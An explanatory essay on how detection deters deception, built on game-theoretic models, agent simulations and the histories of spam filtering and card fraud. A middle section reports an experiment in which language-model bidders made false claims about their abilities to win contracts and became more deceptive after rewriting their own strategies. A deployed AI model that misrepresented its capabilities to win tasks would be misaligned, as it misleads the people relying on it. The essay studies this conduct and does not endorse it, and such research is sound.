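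Cooperation also has to withstand deceivers. Suppose everyone cooperates at the lowest level of sophistication and defects against any agent that it recognises as a threat. A newcomer pays *k* for a higher level, which lets it deceive a cooperator with probability *q*. Each time it succeeds, it gains *g* by cheating instead of cooperating. When it fails, it earns no more than the cooperators do. It therefore outearns them only if

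*q* × *g* > *k*, or equivalently *g* > *k*/*q*.

The ratio *k*/*q* is the effective cost of deception. If there are several higher levels, the effective cost is the lowest of their ratios, because deceivers can choose their level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is stable if the gain from cheating is no larger than the effective cost. Otherwise, no stable population exists.

### What better detection does to the effective cost

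Suppose there is one higher level of sophistication, which costs 0.3 and lets an agent deceive with probability 0.2. The effective cost is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If cheating a cooperator gains 1, a deceiver's expected gain is 0.2, which is less than the cost of 0.3, so it falls behind. If cheating gains 2, as in the exit game, the expected gain is 0.4 and deceivers spread.

If research on detection halves deceivers' chance of success, the effective cost doubles to 3, which deters cheating even when the gain is 2. If the same research also halves the cost of sophistication, the effective cost falls back to 1.5, which is too low to deter cheating at that gain.

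| | Price of sophistication | Chance of deceiving | Effective cost | Gain of 1 | Gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | deterred | not deterred |
| Research halves deceivers' success | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | deterred | deterred |
| It also halves the price | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | deterred | not deterred |

Premise 3 can hold even with some spillover. In the example, with a gain of 2, the research can lower the price of sophistication by up to a third, to 0.2, before cooperation becomes unstable. More generally, the effective cost rises if deceivers' chance of success falls by a larger proportion than the price does.

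A higher effective cost does not always help. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1, for example, would still leave it below a gain of 2, and the population would be as unstable as before. Weak detectors fail in the van sale for a different reason, but improving them also achieves nothing until they cross a threshold.

Deceivers might also skip the first level of deception and use a higher one. Suppose a second level has a cost of 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.5, a ratio of 1.8. Without a detector, deceivers would use the first level, which has a ratio of 1.5. If a detector halves the first level's success but doesn't affect the second, deceivers can switch to the second, so the effective cost rises only to 1.8, not 3. A developer that tested the detector only on crude deceivers would overestimate the protection.

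Heller and Mohlin's model has no separate detector, so the halved success rate in the example comes from outside the model, for instance from a free tool given to every agent.

### How far to trust the theorem

The model treats deceiving and detecting deception as a single ability, so the two are perfectly correlated. Heller and Mohlin say that they are probably not identical in reality, but consider this a reasonable approximation because both seem to draw on theory of mind. The correlation found in people is much weaker, and Heller and Mohlin leave such cases to future research.

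The model also makes deception extremely powerful. The deceiver knows whether it has succeeded and can plant any belief about its own intentions, and its victims cannot learn from similar stories they have heard before. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the cooperative populations would remain stable if deception were weaker. This is plausible, because weaker deception would give newcomers less of an advantage. Assuming such powerful deception therefore probably makes cooperation less stable in the model than it would be in reality.

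The result is too optimistic because it also assumes that agents who are not deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. When Heller and Mohlin let each agent sometimes miss the other's type, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer stable, however costly deception is. AI agents can't read one another perfectly, so meeting the condition on the effective cost does not guarantee stable cooperation among them.

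Cooperation wouldn't necessarily collapse as soon as agents made mistakes. Suppose partners recognised a plain defector nine times out of ten and defected against it. The defector would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, less than half of what cooperators earn from each other. But to pass Heller and Mohlin's test, a population has to hold off every possible kind of newcomer, in every pattern of behaviour that could follow its arrival. They suggest that a less demanding definition of stability, or a study of how populations change over time, might suit this case better.

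One conjecture is that when cooperation isn't stable, the population may cycle between periods when almost everyone is unsophisticated and cooperates and periods when agents with several levels of sophistication coexist and cooperation breaks down. If so, a single snapshot of a market could be misleading, because agents in a mostly honest market may have let their guard down just before deceivers return.

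Sophistication can also leave everyone worse off. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population for Rock-Paper-Scissors, where one side's gain is the other's loss, in which almost everyone acquires an advantage that hardly anyone gets to use. If acquiring the higher level subtracts 1 from an agent's payoff and 90 percent of agents acquire it, every agent averages −0.9, compared with 0 if nobody had acquired it. The gains cancel, as Dafoe and colleagues expected of coercion, but the deduction for sophistication remains.

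### Agents that tell the truth and agents that investigate

Simulations can follow a population whose mix of strategies never settles. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulated 900 agents that could deceive, tell the truth or investigate. Investigators are honest too, but verifying what others tell them lowers their payoff. Occasionally, an agent compares itself with a partner and tends to copy the partner's strategy if the partner is doing better.

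In the main experiments, each of the three strategies beats one of the others and loses to the third. A deceiver gains 0.1 when it meets a truth-teller. An investigator gains 0.15 when it meets a deceiver. A truth-teller gains 0.25 when it meets an investigator, because it doesn't give up any payoff to investigate. The population therefore tends to cycle, with deceivers multiplying among truth-tellers, investigators multiplying among deceivers, and truth-tellers then replacing the investigators. Frank's argument involves the same forces, but they balance out in the exit game and usually don't in these experiments.

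The amount that deception subtracts from a deceiver's payoff matters in this game too. It is 0.4 here, and the payoff formulas produce a cycle only if it is between 0.25 and 0.5. If it is smaller, deceivers beat both other types, and if it is larger, they lose to both.

Song and colleagues then added committed agents that never change strategy. Some runs had committed truth-tellers, which could represent AI systems that are always honest but never question anyone. Others had committed investigators, which are closer to auditors. The two had opposite effects on the agents that could still change:

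| Network | Committed truth-tellers: largest share of deceivers among the other agents | Committed investigators: largest share of truth-tellers among the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 85% (with 13% committed) | 66% (with 29% committed) |
| Scale-free, a few agents with many connections | 89% (with 2% committed) | 74% (with 1% committed) |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 70% (with 30% committed) | 80% (with 20% committed) |

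Committed truth-tellers made deception more common because deceivers could always exploit them. Committed investigators made deception unprofitable, so the remaining agents could tell the truth without the burden of investigating. But adding investigators beyond the shares in the table reduced truth-telling among the other agents, because it disrupted the cycle that had favoured truth-tellers.

Nine committed agents out of 900 had a large effect in the scale-free network. This may be partly because Song and colleagues add up an agent's payoffs from all its partners, so an agent with many connections can look very successful, which leads others to copy it. Real agents with many partners may not have this advantage.

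The result for investigators suggests a way around the problem Frank identified. Exploiters survive in the exit game because cooperators check only when it benefits them. If slightly more than two-thirds of agents always checked, an exploiter would earn less than 3, the payoff of an honest agent that never checked, and exploiters could not become established. Checking lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2, so the agents that checked would earn 2.8, which is more than the 2.7 everyone earns when checking is optional. Each of them would earn more by leaving the checking to others, so an operator or regulator would have to make them check.

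These simulations are weaker evidence about trade than they seem. Every payoff measures how well one agent does relative to another, so two truth-tellers that meet get nothing, and cooperation produces no gains for detection to protect. The simulations also assume that investigation is perfectly reliable. Song and colleagues' finding that penalties for exposed deceivers do not end the cycle is not evidence against fines or lost deposits, because their formula makes the penalty reduce a deceiver's loss to an investigator in these runs. At the highest setting they show, the loss falls from 0.15 to 0.03.

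Whether agents care about relative success also mattered in earlier work by Stefan Sarkadi and his co-authors. As Song and colleagues summarise it, *The evolution of deception* (2021) found that agents can help restore cooperative knowledge sharing by investigating and punishing one another, without a central authority. In Sarkadi's *An arms race in theory-of-mind* (2023), better theory of mind helps agents outthink deceivers but also pushes deceivers to reason at a higher level. Agents can limit the damage from deceivers that reason more deeply than they do only if everyone cares solely about their own payoff. If agents want to do better than others, deception becomes the best strategy.

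For example, a seller that wants to earn as much as possible will give up a deception that loses money, but one that wants to beat its rivals may continue if the rivals lose even more. Developers who rank agents against one another, as is common in tests, may therefore be rewarding the kind of agent that detection deters least.

### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

Language-model agents can change much faster than a population that evolves by imitation. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts and then revise their own instructions. Each of the 50 scenarios has a client and two bidders, whose private profiles list their real abilities, costs and deadlines. In one example, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most 5,000 dollars. One bidder would charge 3,500 dollars but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges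 at least 6,500 dollars, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

The bidders ran on six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. GPT-4o played the client. After a contest, a bidder learned whether it had won, received feedback, reflected on what had happened and rewrote its strategy. It did this only once, and its underlying model did not change.

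The bidders faced no effective detector. The client saw only their public statements and couldn't check them against the profiles. It was instructed to consider whether each bidder had promised to meet the requirements and sounded professional, consistent and reliable. A bidder in a debate could challenge its rival's claims but couldn't check them either. A second copy of GPT-4o audited every statement against the profiles, but only afterwards, so the audit had no influence on who won, and no bidder was ever penalised for lying.

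Deception was already the norm before the bidders revised anything. These are the results when their instructions did not mention deception:

| Model | Contests with at least one false claim, before → after | False claims per contest, before → after | Contests won, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 | 4% → 20% |
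| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 | 6% → 48% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 | 4% → 36% |

All six models deceived somewhat more after revising their strategies, and Ying and colleagues conclude that agents become more deceptive because deception helps them win. But the number of false claims rose by about a tenth on average, while the share of bidding contests won rose more than sixfold, so extra lying seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The models may have told more effective lies or learned to write better proposals.

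Some of the figures are also puzzling. Before revision, the two bidders' reported win rates add up to no more than 16 percent for any model, although the client was told to choose one of them. When each bidder makes a single proposal, the share of contests with a lie should equal the share of turns with a lie, but for Qwen the paper reports 88 percent of contests and 52 percent of turns. These discrepancies make the size of the changes less believable than their direction.

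Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but their experiment does not test whether newcomers could outearn the deceivers. Observing an agent revise its strategy once shows which way it moves first, but not where a population ends up after successful agents have spread and clients have learned from bad contracts.

In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three of the models, some agents received advice before they revised their strategies. Some were advised not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. Lies then appeared in about 40 percent of turns, compared with roughly 80 percent for Gemini and Qwen when they revised freely. But the number of separate false claims per contest rose from a typical level of about 3.7 to more than five for Gemini and Kimi. Ying and colleagues interpret this as honest agents needing more intense rhetoric.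 However, they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so the increase means that these agents made more false claims in fewer turns.

Agents could still win after receiving honest advice, and Gemini won every contest. When the researchers applied strategies developed in one scenario to nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies based on advice to deceive. With honest advice, Qwen won 67 percent, far above the 11 to 22 percent for agents that had not revised their strategies. Deceptive strategies transferred better, perhaps because a promise to meet every requirement works on any client that cannot check it.

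In Heller and Mohlin's terms, the effective cost of deception in these contests was close to zero. A bidder needed only one round of reflection to become a better liar, and the client could not expose it. Heller and Mohlin's theorem predicts that cooperation will not be stable under these conditions, and the drift towards more lying fits that prediction. The warning about reputation was empty because nobody in the contest could catch a liar, so the experiment leaves open whether a real risk of detection would have kept the bidders honest.

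## What happened in spam filtering

Email providers, unlike the client in the bidding contests, have been exposing deceptive senders for decades. This has produced a detect-evade cycle, in which senders change their methods when a detector improves, and the detector's makers then revise it.

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is not always deceptive. A message offering cheap pills may come from someone who does sell them. But a spammer who disguises the offer as ordinary mail is deceiving in the functional sense, because the disguise works only if the filter misclassifies the message.

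### Keywords, word weights and padding

The simplest filters follow fixed rules, such as blocking every message that contains "Viagra". Spammers got around that rule by writing "vi@gra", and someone has to write a new rule for each new spelling. The original rule also blocks a patient's message asking a doctor about the drug.

Statistical filters weigh all the words in a message. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It then treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Here are some made-up frequencies:

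| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| pills | 4% | 0.2% | 20 |
| today | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | 0.25 |
| attached | 3% | 12% | 0.25 |

Suppose half of all email is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. For the message "Cheap pills today", the filter multiplies the ratios: 8 × 20 × 0.5 = 80. The odds are now 80 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If the filter blocks anything above 10 to 1, it blocks this message. (Real filters usually add the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same answer.)

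The spammer could write "p!lls" instead. A filter that has never seen this spelling has no evidence about it, so the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the message gets through. Or the spammer could pad the message with innocent words. Adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the odds to 80 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 5 to 1, and the message still advertises pills.

Filter makers responded by retraining filters on recent mail. Users supply many of the examples by marking messages as spam, and Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes how these reports help the software as filter makers and spammers adapt to each other.

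Retraining works well against odd spellings. Hardly any honest sender writes "p!lls", so the misspelling soon becomes a clearer sign of spam than "pills" itself. Padding is harder to deal with because honest senders use the same words. If spammers used "meeting" so much that it appeared in 16 percent of spam, its ratio would rise from 0.25 to 2. An honest email containing "cheap" and "meeting" would then score 16 instead of 2, and the filter would block it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews a test in which padding raised the filter's false alarm rate.

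One countermeasure in that review is to give less weight to words that a spammer could easily guess. The filter then relies more on words particular to the recipient, such as a client's name. A spammer writing to millions of strangers doesn't know these words.

### A filter that expects the disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the exchange between filter and spammer into a formal game. It has three steps:

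1. The filter learns its word weights from mail that nobody has disguised.
2. The spammer, who knows all the weights, finds the cheapest set of changes that gets each message through. If the changes would cost more than getting through is worth, the spammer sends the message unaltered.
3. The filter works out what this spammer would do. When a message looks innocent, it considers which spam messages the spammer could have turned into that one, and how likely each of them was.

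In the pills example, a spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops after two, because the odds are then 5 to 1 and the message passes. Disguised spam therefore tends to score just below the blocking threshold, so a message at 5 to 1 is suspicious. An email far below the threshold probably comes from an honest sender.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message or, in a separate test, replace up to 20 words with synonyms. These are the results when wrongly blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing spam:

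| Filter and spammer | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Spammers defeated the ordinary filter completely by adding words to their messages, but designing the filter to anticipate this restored its original performance. Synonyms were harder to anticipate, though the improved filter still caught about two-thirds of the spam. False alarms also fell, because a spammer who disguises nearly every message rarely sends one that looks like ordinary spam, so a message that does look that way is less likely to be spam than it would otherwise be.

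The test favoured the filter, however, because the spammer knew every weight but did not know that the filter was designed to detect disguised spam. A spammer who knew this could add a few more words than necessary, so that the message no longer scored just below the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns. In the added-words version, the contest never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers had overused an innocent word, the retrained filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped the word until the filter treated it as innocent again, and went back to using it. Throughout, the filter did better when it anticipated the added words than when it ignored them.

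### How a spammer finds the right words

Real spammers can't read a filter's weights. In the 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well spammers could do without that access. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight, but maximum entropy training sets the weights to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

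Padding spam with random dictionary words made it look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. Common English words helped, but a typical blocked message needed about 850 to 2,100 of them to get through. The best guesses were words that were frequent in public text, such as news articles, and rare in spam. It took 112 of these words to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 to get half past the maximum entropy filter.

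A spammer with an account on the email service can do better by sending test messages to that account. The spammer starts with one message that passes the filter and one that the filter blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The message is now so close to the threshold that adding one innocent word can get it through, so the spammer tries different words and keeps the ones that work.

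| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Using the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Searching for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less ordinary spam than the naive Bayes filter, but spammers could beat it much more easily by adding words to their messages. It gave some words very large weights, so a few well-chosen words could outweigh everything else. Limiting the weights meant that spammers needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that even tighter limits would make it less accurate on ordinary spam.

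They also point out that the value of testing depends on how many people use the filter. Sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. If many AI agents relied on the same lie detector, a deceiver would have more reason to spend time probing it.

### What retraining can and can't do

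Retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. In their preliminary experiment, padding spam with words found through test messages reduced the amount blocked by between 63 and almost 100 percent. After they retrained the filters on a sample that included padded spam, both blocked about as much as before the attack.

But the spammer in this experiment did not respond to the retraining. The padding in the final test came from the same lists as the padding in the retraining sample, so the experiment shows that a filter can recover from a known attack. Lowd and Meek assume, and say they hope, that filters can learn faster than spammers can find new words.

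Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. In experiments with SpamBayes, an open-source filter, an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter unusable. A well-informed attacker could keep a particular legitimate email out of the victim's inbox 90 percent of the time. A business could use this to block a competitor's bid, much as a trusted Werewolf player directs suspicion at an honest rival.

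Another defence is to look for strings of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek rejected it because spammers could copy paragraphs from the internet that contained the right words, or have a language model write sentences around them. That took some effort in 2005 but takes almost none today. Current language models can also help filters identify a message's purpose, so we can't determine from the older experiments whether spammers or filters have gained more from these models.

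### Judging the sender instead of the message

Spammers can choose every word they send, but they have less control over their reputation. Many email providers consult blacklists of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. Some blacklists use spam traps, which are email accounts that exist only to attract spam. If a computer sends mail to enough of these accounts, its address goes on the list, and providers can refuse its messages without reading them.

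Spammers responded by sending mail through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In the spring of 2008, a team of computer scientists infiltrated one called Storm and observed its instructions. Of the 40,864 hijacked computers that sent delivery reports, 81 percent appeared on the blacklist the team monitored. Most of these were already listed when the team first saw them receive instructions to send spam. Of those listed later, half were added within an hour and a half.

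The botnet could keep sending spam because it had many computers and not every provider used a blacklist. Most of the domains the team examined were less likely to accept spam from blacklisted computers, but other defences may explain part of the difference.

The team also added its own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About 1 in 15,000 of the botnet's pharmacy advertisements reached the inbox at Gmail, 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about 1 in 760.

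These hit rates are very high, but they come from a few accounts and a single campaign, and the team warned against using them to rank the services. Microsoft, which owned Hotmail, was one of the companies supporting the research. The figures also don't show how much legitimate mail the filters blocked. Content filtering doesn't explain all of the blocking either, since Hotmail refused most of the Storm spam on arrival, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder.

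A sender's reputation is useful only if others can't send mail under the sender's name, and the sender's address on an email is easy to forge. Sender authentication makes forgery harder. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, add a digital signature that receivers check, and tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks. Google and Yahoo have required authentication from bulk senders since 2024.

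Authentication helps honest senders show that a message is theirs, which the honest seller in the used-car market could not do. It doesn't show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain, sometimes for less than a dollar, and authenticate it correctly. The proportion of email that passes authentication is therefore a poor measure of how much spam the rules have stopped. The inbox rates from 2008 can't be used to judge the present, because they predate these rules and modern language models.

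Removing a large sender can have more effect than blocking its messages one at a time. According to Conversable Economist, worldwide email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer was shut down in 2009. This suggests that a few operations sent much of the traffic, though the figure doesn't measure how long other spammers took to replace the lost spam.

### What a million messages earn

Storm's spammers kept going even though few people saw their messages. To find out what the spammers earned, the researchers changed the links in some of the spam to lead to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy showed an error at checkout, so nobody could pay, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

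| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the copied pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 orders were worth 2,731.88 dollars, or about 7.86 dollars for every million messages sent. At the time, commercial spammers charged almost 80 dollars per million, about ten times as much. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves instead of selling their services. They estimated that they had observed about 1.5 percent of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's sales at roughly 7,000 dollars a day. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 28 orders.

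Spam that tricked people into running a program succeeded far more often per message. Another Storm campaign sent 83.7 million messages that pretended to deliver an electronic postcard, and 316 people ran the researchers' harmless substitute for the botnet's software, about 47 times the rate of pharmacy sales. A filter that stopped nearly all advertising could therefore still leave outright deception profitable.

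Such a low success rate can still be profitable, because Heller and Mohlin's effective cost of deception also depends on the price of each attempt. Storm made one pharmacy sale for every 12.4 million messages. Each sale brought in about 98 dollars, but at 80 dollars per million messages it would have cost about 990 dollars. To make a profit, Storm's operators would have had to send messages for less than 7.86 dollars per million.

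Content filters raise the spammer's cost per successful message by blocking some of the messages. If a filter halved the number of pharmacy messages that got through, and sales fell in proportion, Storm would earn only 3.93 dollars per million messages sent. But the spammer could undo this by improving the wording or by sending several versions of each message in the hope that one got through. One economic model shows that filtering can make spam worse for this reason, much as a weak detector leads the van seller to lie more often.

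Charging for each message raises the effective cost regardless of its content. A charge of one hundredth of a cent would come to 100 dollars per million messages, almost 13 times what Storm earned from that many. A newsletter with 10,000 subscribers would pay one dollar per issue. The charge would hurt spammers far more than honest senders, whose recipients are much more likely to want the mail. In the 2000s, economists proposed charges of a fraction of a cent, but email providers did not adopt them at the time.

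Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost 20 billion dollars a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about 200 million dollars worldwide. Victims therefore lost roughly 100 dollars for each dollar of revenue. This cost estimate is more cautious than the 50 billion dollars that other authors often cited. They add that the cost would have been much higher without private investment in anti-spam technology, so filters were protecting people even though they had not stopped the spam.

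Small profits make spammers vulnerable to higher costs. A press article, *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, quotes Rao and Reiley, who recommend adding economic measures, such as interfering with payments, to technical filtering. They argue that higher operating costs could make many campaigns unprofitable when sending a million emails costs 20 to 50 dollars.

### The banks behind the advertisements

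For a 2011 study, another team of researchers bought goods from websites advertised in spam and traced the payments to find out which operating costs would be hardest to avoid. They obtained transaction information for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, measured by spam volume.

Spammers could replace most of their other resources cheaply. New domain names could cost less than a dollar each, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. But opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and the bank or payment company could hold back some of the merchant's money if there was trouble. The researchers suggested that American banks refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. They expected that American banks could update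 a list of those banks faster than spammers could find new ones.

Brand owners soon began using test purchases to find the accounts of people selling counterfeit goods, then complained to card networks such as Visa. One large software company pursued every group selling pirated software, including those selling other companies' products. The computer scientist Stefan Savage told Krebs on Security (2012) that this had nearly shut down the market. A few sellers survived by dropping that company's products. Savage had worked on the research behind the approach, so he had an interest in its success, but the sellers' own messages support his claim. One group told its members in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new way to process payments.

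Researchers also followed what happened after sellers of pirated software or pharmaceuticals stopped using a payment account. They compared accounts that had received a complaint with those that had not:

| Next purchase from the same group of sellers | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
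| Did not succeed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to other banks. This is displacement, in which deceivers move from a guarded channel to a less guarded one. The sellers still lost sales while they looked for a new bank, and they could forfeit money held by the old one, in many cases more than a million dollars.

The results were stronger for pirated software, where no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints closed, than for pharmaceuticals, where the figure was 4 of 32. The researchers attribute the difference to the software company's decision to pursue every seller and every new account. Complaints against the pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmaceutical market was larger and more profitable. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few accounts.

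The card networks could also act on whole categories of merchants. According to Krebs on Security, Visa changed its rules in mid-2011 to classify pharmaceutical sales explicitly as high risk. That category can include honest online pharmacies, so a measure that raises spammers' costs may also raise costs for some legitimate businesses.

The sellers then built detectors of their own. Some began telephoning new customers to check their orders, which made undercover purchases slower and more expensive. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how, by 2016, payment companies that served counterfeiters were trying to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. They combined ordinary anti-fraud software with blacklists they shared with one another.

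## What happened in payment fraud

Banks and card companies publish how much money fraudsters take each year, so it is easier in payment fraud than in spam filtering to see whether detection keeps protecting honest people after deceivers adapt.

In unauthorised fraud, a criminal pays with someone else's card or account and has to make the bank's system treat the payment as the account holder's own. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. For example, someone selling a van that doesn't exist only has to convince the buyer, who then makes a genuine payment.

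### How a bank scores a payment

The bank's software compares each card payment with the customer's usual amounts, shops, places and devices. Suppose a customer who mostly buys groceries in Leeds orders a £500 phone at 3 a.m. for delivery to a new address. Each unusual feature raises the estimated probability of fraud. If that probability is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment, asks the customer to confirm it or passes it to an analyst.

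The best threshold for checking a payment depends on the amount. Suppose a check costs the bank £5 in staff time and annoyance if the payment is honest, and saves the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should check a £500 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 1 percent, but a £50 payment only if it is above about 9 percent. A thief who takes small sums can therefore behave more suspiciously without being stopped.

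Fraud is so rare that false alarms are hard to avoid. If 200 payments in a million are fraudulent, a detector that catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of honest payments will raise about seven false alarms for every fraud it catches.

Bolton and Hand (2002) reviewed the early methods in *Statistical Fraud Detection*. They considered prevention the best way to reduce fraud but warned that fraudsters, given time, usually get round it, so banks also need to detect fraud. Some methods learn from past payments labelled as fraudulent or honest, so they are good at recognising familiar tricks. Others look for spending that is unusual for the customer. These need no labels and can catch new tricks, but they also flag honest customers who go on holiday.

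### Labels that arrive late or never

A thief knows immediately whether a fraudulent payment went through, but the bank that approved it often learns of the fraud only when the customer complains. For card fraud this may take several days, according to research cited in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), but payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

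Suppose a thief finds a kind of purchase that the model doesn't flag and makes £10,000 a day from it. If customers take 30 days to complain and the bank retrains its model monthly, the trick works for about 45 days on average and earns £450,000. Retraining weekly would only shorten this to about 34 days, because the bank would still have to wait 30 days for complaints. If customers complained after five days, weekly retraining would end the trick in eight or nine days.

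When a bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent, because an honest customer may simply use another card and a thief has no reason to complain. If thieves stop ordering phones at 3 a.m., the bank's fraud model may therefore keep refusing honest customers who order them then. If the bank retrains the model only on payments it approved, the new model will have few examples of the frauds that the old one was best at stopping.

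*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) analyses both problems and a partial remedy, which is to seek labels for a random sample of cases. A bank could do this by approving some payments it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 100 such payments of £200 each and 60 turn out to be fraudulent. The bank has lost £12,000, but it can now estimate that 40 percent of its refusals affect honest customers, give or take ten percentage points.

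Banks can also look for changes in payments without waiting for labels. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a way to do this at American Express. It uses statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine starts producing abnormal parts. In their tests, it detected changes better than earlier methods with the same limits on computing. But *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites research showing that, without labels, a monitor can only detect changes in what payments look like, so it misses cases where payments look the same as before but are now more likely to be fraudulent.

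### Chip cards and the move online

A magnetic stripe gives the payment terminal the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes the chip much harder to copy. But the chip doesn't protect against fraud when someone types a card number into a website.

The United States adopted chip cards rapidly between 2015 and 2016. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, published the Federal Reserve's figures for those two years:

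| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| All remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent in person | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent remotely | $15.45 | $18.71 |

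In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, about one and a half times as much.

Part of the increase in remote fraud came from growth in remote shopping, which would have raised fraud even at the same fraud rate. If the 2015 fraud rates had applied to 2016 spending, in-person fraud would have been about $3.79 billion and remote fraud about $3.77 billion. Actual in-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower and remote fraud $0.80 billion higher, so the remote increase offset about 90 percent of the in-person decrease. The fraud rate for all card payments barely changed, from $13.55 to $13.46 per $10,000.

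This looks like displacement, as when sellers who advertised through spam switched banks after complaints. Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited conclusions, and the figures can't show whether the same criminals moved online. But their separate survey of banks found that the remote share of card fraud hardly changed between 2012 and 2015, before chips were common. So the sudden shift in 2016 probably didn't just continue an older trend.

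The British record covers a longer period and is more encouraging. Counterfeit card fraud fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the trade association's members. UK Finance attributes the decline since 2008 to chips. Criminals still copy magnetic stripes in Britain, but typically use the counterfeits in countries that have not fully switched to chip and PIN.

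Remote card fraud in Britain was almost the same in 2025 (£423.5 million) as in 2016 (£432.3 million), although people spent much more on their cards. Card fraud of all kinds fell by about a third, from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. So displacement did not cancel all of the gain from better defences, though the figures don't show how much of that gain came from chips.

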